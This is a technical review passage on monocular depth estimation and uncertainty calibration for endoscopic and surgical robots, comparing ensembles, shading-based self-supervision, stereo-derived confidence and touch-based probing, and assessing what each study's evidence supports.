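Large general models can still be inaccurate in endoscopy. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Monocular 2D and 3D Perception of Endoluminal Scenes*, tested several networks on computer-generated endoscopy images. Metric3D, used without further training, had a relative error of 24%, and EndoOmni, a model built for endoscopy, had 27%. Depth Anything reached 11% after fine-tuning on similar images, and their own network reached 7%. Accuracy seems to depend on training with images that closely resemble the test images, but images from patients rarely come with measured depths.

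Deterministic networks are now accurate to a few millimetres on a phantom colon. *EndoStreamDepth* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adapts Depth Anything V2 to colonoscopy video by adding modules that carry information from frame to frame. On a phantom with depths of up to 100 mm, its root-mean-square error was 2.7 mm, compared with 3.5 mm for Depth Anything V2. Much of the gain came from rotating, blurring and fogging the training images, which alone lowered the error of a single-frame version from 3.5 to 3.1 mm. The network is meant for the control loop of a surgical robot, but it does not estimate how far off each predicted distance may be.

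### Light that weakens with distance

The lamp beside the camera provides a depth cue that daylight does not. If a surface at distance d reflects a share ρ of the light that reaches it (its albedo), and the light arrives at an angle θ from the perpendicular, then

brightness ∝ ρ · cos θ / d²

Tissue at 40 mm therefore appears a quarter as bright as the same tissue at 20 mm. This resolves the pinhole ambiguity, because a colon twice as large and twice as far away has the same outlines in the image but is only a quarter as bright. Under a distant light such as the sun, the two images would be identical. Rodríguez Puigvert notes that a nearby lamp makes the problem well-posed if the albedo is constant. If the camera adjusts its gain automatically, the absolute brightness is lost, but the ratio between two points' distances can still be recovered.

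*LightDepth* (Rodríguez-Puigvert, Batlle and colleagues, 2023) used this cue to train a network without measured depths or a second view. The network predicts a depth and an albedo for each pixel. A program then calculates the surface's slope from the depths and renders the image that the surface would produce under the endoscope's lamp. The loss is the difference between the rendered and real images. The same comparison can refine the depth of each new image after training. On a phantom colon, the results came close to those of the best supervised network.

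The method requires calibrating each endoscope, because cameras do not record brightness in proportion to light. With a typical correction for human vision, cutting the light to a quarter lowers the pixel value to about 53% of its original level, not 25%. A more basic difficulty is albedo, the fraction of light that tissue reflects. If tissue reflects 20% less light than the network assumes, the estimated distance is 12% too large. Blood or dark tissue can therefore seem farther away than it is, which is the dangerous direction of error when an instrument is advancing. A dark pixel may show a dark surface nearby or a pale one farther away, and a single depth estimate does not include this uncertainty.

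### Ensembles in the colon

Rodriguez-Puigvert, Recasens and colleagues (2021) were the first to test Bayesian depth networks on colonoscopy images, in *On the Uncertain Single-View Depths in Colonoscopies*. They used deep ensembles of 18 networks because larger ensembles brought no significant improvement. Each network had a learned error scale.

The researchers first used computer-generated images of a colon with 15 combinations of texture and lighting, 6,550 for training and 720 for testing. One ensemble learned from the true depths, another from the output of COLMAP, which reconstructs a scene from many overlapping photographs, and a third through self-supervised training. Depths from COLMAP and self-supervision have no absolute scale, so the researchers rescaled them to match the medians of the true depths.

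The AUCE in this study is signed, and zero is still the best score. A positive value means the intervals contain the true value less often than they should (overconfidence), and a negative value means they contain it more often than they should (underconfidence). The last column of the table converts the score into the ratio of the stated to the actual standard deviation, assuming Gaussian errors.

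| Training signal | Relative error | Root-mean-square error | δ₁ | AUCE | Stated ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True depths | 0.050 | 3.0 mm | 0.978 | +0.190 | 0.5 |
| COLMAP depths | 0.172 | 7.4 mm | 0.852 | −0.116 | 1.5 |
| Self-supervised | 0.179 | 7.6 mm | 0.792 | −0.152 | 1.6 |

The most accurate ensemble was the overconfident one, and by the same conversion its 90% intervals would contain the true depth about 62% of the time. The self-supervised ensemble's uncertainty comes only from disagreement among its members, because the error scale it learns is for colour rather than depth. If its members each learned a different depth scale, as Poggi and colleagues suspected of their video-trained ensembles, they would disagree widely, which may explain the ensemble's underconfidence.

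### A student that allows for its teacher's doubts

The researchers then used a recording of one real colonoscopy from the EndoMapper dataset. The recording had no measured depths to train on, so they adapted self-teaching. The teacher, the ensemble trained on synthetic images with true depths, labeled the real images for the student.

An ordinary student treats all the teacher's depths as equally reliable. The new version, called the uncertain teacher, adds the teacher's variance to the student's own:

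Loss = |μ − t| / σ + log σ, where σ² = σ_T² + σ_S²

Here t is the teacher's depth and σ_T its total uncertainty, while μ and σ_S are the student's depth and error scale. Where σ_T is large, σ is also large and the label has little influence. Including the teacher's uncertainty also reduces the error scale that the student learns. If the student's depth typically differs from the label by 3 mm, an ordinary student learns a scale of 3 mm. If the teacher's uncertainty is 2.5 mm, the new student learns a scale of only about 1.7 mm, because 2.5² + 1.7² ≈ 3².

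All the methods in the next table are again ensembles of 18.

| Method | Relative error | Root-mean-square error (no unit given) | δ₁ | AUCE | Stated ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on synthetic images only | 0.240 | 2.60 | 0.645 | −0.148 | 1.6 |
| Self-supervised on real images | 0.371 | 4.60 | 0.417 | −0.273 | 2.7 |
| Ordinary student | 0.234 | 2.53 | 0.657 | −0.328 | 3.6 |
| Uncertain teacher | 0.230 | 2.46 | 0.667 | −0.129 | 1.5 |

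Allowing for the teacher's uncertainty moved the student's AUCE from −0.328 to −0.129 and slightly lowered its depth error. Both students were underconfident, but the ordinary student was much more so. The gain over the ensemble trained on synthetic data was far smaller, from −0.148 to −0.129 in AUCE and from 24% to 23% in relative error, and that ensemble needs no second round of training.

The relative error of the synthetic-trained ensemble rose from 5% on synthetic images to 24% on real ones, which makes it hard to accept Rodriguez-Puigvert and colleagues' conclusion that the change is not significant. More encouragingly, the ensemble's predicted uncertainty rose by even more than its error, from about half of what it should have been to 1.6 times what it should have been. In contrast, when Sudhakar and colleagues tested an indoor ensemble on outdoor scenes, its predicted uncertainty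 stayed low while its errors grew.

The reference depths limit what these results can show. The researchers reconstructed them with COLMAP from the same video, so the references contain errors and cover only surfaces that COLMAP could match between frames. COLMAP works worst on reflections, fluid and moving tissue. The researchers had also removed more than half of the 14,400 frames because of poor visibility. The test therefore leaves out many of the conditions in which a warning would matter most.

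The errors on real images are also not in true millimetres, because a COLMAP reconstruction has no absolute scale. The paper gives millimetres only for the synthetic images. From synthetic to real images, the relative error rose almost fivefold while the root-mean-square error fell from 3.0 to 2.6. If both root-mean-square errors were in millimetres, the real scenes would have to be several times shallower. The unit does not affect coverage if depths and uncertainties are scaled by the same factor, but the paper does not mention this step.

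According to the paper, the uncertain teacher gives the closest correlation between error and uncertainty. However, AUCE measures coverage, and the study reports neither AUSE nor a rank correlation. Its example images do show high data uncertainty at reflections and depth edges, and high model uncertainty in the deepest parts of the colon.

### How much clearance does an instrument need?

Suppose a network estimates that a tool is 5 mm from the tissue, and the procedure requires a clearance of at least 1 mm. The estimate leaves 4 mm to spare. If the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 mm, the chance that the tool is too close is 2%. The chance rises to 9% with a standard deviation of 3 mm, and to 16% with 4 mm.

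Overconfidence makes such a calculation dangerous. If the network predicts an uncertainty of 2 mm but the true uncertainty is 1.9 times as large, as for the ensemble trained on true depths, the risk is 14% instead of 2%.

Underconfidence can make the robot useless by leaving it no allowed position. A planner with a 1% chance constraint keeps an expected clearance of 1 mm plus 2.33 predicted standard deviations. If the true standard deviation is 1 mm and the network predicts it correctly, the tool has to stay 3.3 mm from the wall. If the prediction is 1.5 times too large, the clearance grows to 4.5 mm. If it is 3.6 times too large, the clearance grows to 9.4 mm, which is impossible in an airway 18 mm wide, where the tool can be at most 9 mm from the nearest wall.

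Clearance is the difference between the tool's depth and the tissue's depth, so any error common to both cancels out. If each depth has a standard deviation of 2 mm, the chance of a breach is 8% when the errors are independent and less than 0.1% when their correlation is 0.8. None of the surgical studies discussed here reports this correlation, so an error measured over whole images is not enough to determine how safe a given clearance is.

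### Confidence inside and beside the depth map

Some systems use uncertainty to improve the depth map itself. Du and colleagues built a network with a convolutional branch, which handles edges well but makes errors at reflections, and a transformer branch, which is unaffected by reflections but loses detail. Each branch predicts a depth and an uncertainty at each pixel, and the network gives more weight to the branch with lower uncertainty there. They trained the network only on simulated images and inspected its results on real colonoscopies by eye.

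The network's loss is 2 log σ + e² / (2σ²), where e is the depth error and σ is the predicted standard deviation. The log term is twice the usual size, so the σ that minimizes the loss is 0.71 times the typical error. This bias has little effect when the network compares two branches that share it, but a planner that used σ directly would underestimate the depth error.

Asad, Colleoni and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-aware Monocular Depth Estimation for Minimally Invasive Surgery*, took their confidence from stereo images. They work at Medtronic, which makes the Hugo surgical robot, and they fine-tuned five stereo-matching networks on its recordings. Where smoke, blur or reflections spoil the view, the five networks disagree about how far a pixel shifts between the two images. If v is the variance of their answers, then

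confidence = exp(−v / (2 × 0.7²))

Perfect agreement gives a confidence of 1. A standard deviation of 0.7 pixels gives 0.61, and one of 1.4 pixels gives 0.14. During training, the confidence multiplies the loss at each pixel, so unreliable depths have less influence on the single-camera network. A small extra output learns to predict the confidence, so the finished network needs only one image.

The main test used one clinical video held out of training. Together, the weighted loss and the confidence output lowered the average error at hand-marked points on the instruments from 2.04 to 1.79 mm and raised the share of points within 2 mm from 72.4% to 77.9%. The relative error over whole images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. On two public in vivo datasets, it fell only slightly, from 14.0% to 13.7% and from 8.3% to 8.0%. At the marked points, the weighted loss alone lowered the error to 1.76 mm and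 the confidence output alone to 1.81 mm. These points are all on instruments, whose shape and size the network learned in training, so errors on tissue may be larger.

Asad and colleagues call their confidence targets calibrated, but they do not compare the predicted confidence with the depth error, and no robot or surgeon acted on that confidence. The output also predicts whether stereo networks would agree with each other, rather than the depth error. If the single-camera network misjudged the scale of an organ in a clear view, the stereo networks would still agree, so the confidence would be high.

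### Choosing where to touch

A robot can also reduce its uncertainty by touching the tissue. *ProbeMDE* (Jordan, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) uses a thin robotic arm that extends from an endoscope in the windpipe. When the arm touches tissue, a wire in it registers a sharp change in capacitance, and the arm's position then gives the depth of that point. Each touch takes time, so the aim is to learn as much as possible from a few.

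The system works in rounds:

1. An ensemble of depth networks receives the image and a map of the depths measured so far, and predicts a full depth map.
2. The program averages the variance between the networks over all pixels.
3. It calculates how this average would respond to a depth measurement at each pixel, using the gradient with respect to the input map.
4. It selects five points where a measurement should lower the variance most. An algorithm called Stein variational gradient descent moves the candidates towards promising areas while pushing them apart, so that they do not all land in one place.
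5. The arm moves along the line of sight through each point until it touches tissue, and the next round begins.

The gradient matters because the most uncertain pixel is not always the most informative one to touch. Touching the bottom of a small, dark recess may correct only the depth of that recess, while touching a large wall may correct much of the map.

For the simulated tests, Jordan and colleagues built virtual airways from scans of 13 pig windpipes, with pieces of chicken as tumours. They used 12 other windpipes for the physical tests. The table gives results after 25 touches. The network without touches is a separate network trained only on images.

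| Choice of points | Simulation: relative error | Simulation: δ₁ | Physical: relative error | Physical: δ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No touches | 0.352 | 0.580 | – | – |
| Random | 0.167 | 0.785 | 0.242 | 0.452 |
| Highest variance | 0.171 | 0.777 | 0.261 | 0.377 |
| Largest gradient | 0.164 | 0.782 | 0.264 | 0.392 |
| Gradient, spread out (ProbeMDE) | 0.162 | 0.791 | 0.250 | 0.432 |

Touching the tissue more than halved the error in simulation, but touching random points achieved 97% of that improvement. Choosing the points with the highest variance did slightly worse than choosing at random. In the physical tests, random selection beat ProbeMDE on three of eight measures, including both shown, while ProbeMDE had a 5% lower root-mean-square error. The experiment therefore strongly supports combining touch with vision, but it is weak evidence for using uncertainty to decide where to touch.

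For the physical comparison, the researchers moved each selected point to the nearest location where they already had a touch measurement, so the scores show how useful different sets of measurements were, not how well a robot performs when it can choose any point to touch. The method also assumes that the scene stays still between the photograph and the last touch, but soft tissue moves when a robot presses on it.

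### A flexible robot with an uncertainty display

Wei and colleagues built software for a robot with two flexible instruments that reach the colon or bladder through natural openings. The software estimates the shape of each instrument and the depth of the scene from one camera. The network predicts a probability distribution for each of the four angles that describe an instrument, so the shape estimate comes with an uncertainty, but the depth estimate does not.

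A screen shows the surgeon the estimated shape and its uncertainty, and the software highlights uncertainty values above 1. In two of the failures the paper illustrates, much of an instrument had left the picture, and the uncertainty rose to about 1.5. The warning is useful, but it does not change the robot's movements.

The paper's largest reported benefit came from correcting for the endoscope's rotation, which does not involve depth or uncertainty. When the endoscope rotates, the surgeon's controls no longer match the picture. Realigning them using the estimated rotation cut the time for a tracing task from 233 to 66 seconds for experienced users and from 254 to 72 seconds for beginners.

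The system uses the depth map to display the distance between an instrument's tip and a marked spot on the tissue. In a demonstration with two touches, this distance fell and rose as expected, but the researchers did not compare it with a measured distance. The root-mean-square depth error of 4.0 mm comes from computer-generated images, and the paper lists better absolute depth as future work. Delay adds further error because each image takes 47 milliseconds to process. In that time, a tool moving at 20 mm/s travels 0.9 mm, almost the whole clearance in the example above.

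Only ProbeMDE uses uncertainty to choose what a robot does:

| Study | Tested on | What the uncertainty describes | How the system uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Puigvert and colleagues | Synthetic colon; recording of one patient | Depth | Weights the training labels |
| Du and colleagues | Simulated images; recorded colonoscopies | Depth | Combines two predictions |
| Asad and colleagues | Animal organs and an artificial one; recorded surgery | Agreement between stereo networks | Weights the training; outputs a map |
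| Jordan and colleagues | Simulated airways; pig windpipes ex vivo | Depth | Selects points to touch |
| Wei and colleagues | Colon phantom; pig organs ex vivo | Shape of the instruments | Displays it to the surgeon |

### Stereo cameras, force sensors and the surgeon

A second camera is the most direct alternative. With lenses 5 mm apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, tissue at 50 mm shifts by 100 pixels between the two images, and a matching error of one pixel changes the depth by 0.5 mm. At 100 mm, the same error changes it by 2 mm. Stereo endoscopes are common in robotic surgery of the abdomen, where the instruments are wider. They still fail where smoke, reflections or smooth tissue prevent a match, and Asad and colleagues add that their calibration can drift. Stereo depth therefore also needs an uncertainty estimate, though the underlying measurement is much better.

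A robot's joint sensors can supply the scale that a single camera lacks. *Distilled Visual and Robot Kinematics Embeddings for Metric Depth Estimation* (2022) combines the robot's recorded motion with self-supervised depth estimation. On SCARED, a surgical dataset, the method estimated absolute distance about as accurately as typical stereo methods. It reduces one source of error but does not estimate how much error remains.

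Force sensors address a different hazard, which is pressing too hard on tissue. Instruments have to touch tissue to do their work, and Wei and colleagues regard collisions with the surrounding anatomy as inevitable in such narrow spaces, so a limit on distance cannot define safety by itself. A force sensor can stop a push that is too hard, regardless of the depth map, but it responds only after contact, which is too late for a hot cutting tip. Wei and colleagues object to sensors embedded in flexible instruments because of their cost, wear and safety risks. They are discussing shape sensors, but much of their objection would also apply to force sensors.

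The usual safeguard is a surgeon who controls every movement and, when smoke fills the view, can wait for it to clear or pull the instrument back. Depth errors then matter mainly when the surgeon relies on a displayed distance or measurement. This weakens the case for elaborate uncertainty estimates in today's systems, though a polyp size shown with an interval could still be more useful than a single number. None of these studies tested whether surgeons make better decisions when shown the uncertainty. Frequent false warnings could also distract them.

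No study described here reports a patient outcome. Researchers tested software on clinical recordings after the procedures, and ran the robot experiments on phantoms and animal organs. A co-author of the flexible-robot paper led a team that used a robot to remove bladder tumours from a patient in 2024, but the paper describes no test of its perception software in a living person. These studies therefore contain no evidence that estimating depth uncertainty has prevented an injury, or that a deterministic depth network has caused one. It is also unclear how accurate depth estimates must be. Wei and colleagues cite as a benchmark a laser-based method that measures polyps to within about 1.5 mm, but they know of no established accuracy limits for particular procedures. They propose setting such limits with clinicians and judging future systems by whether surgeons complete their tasks.
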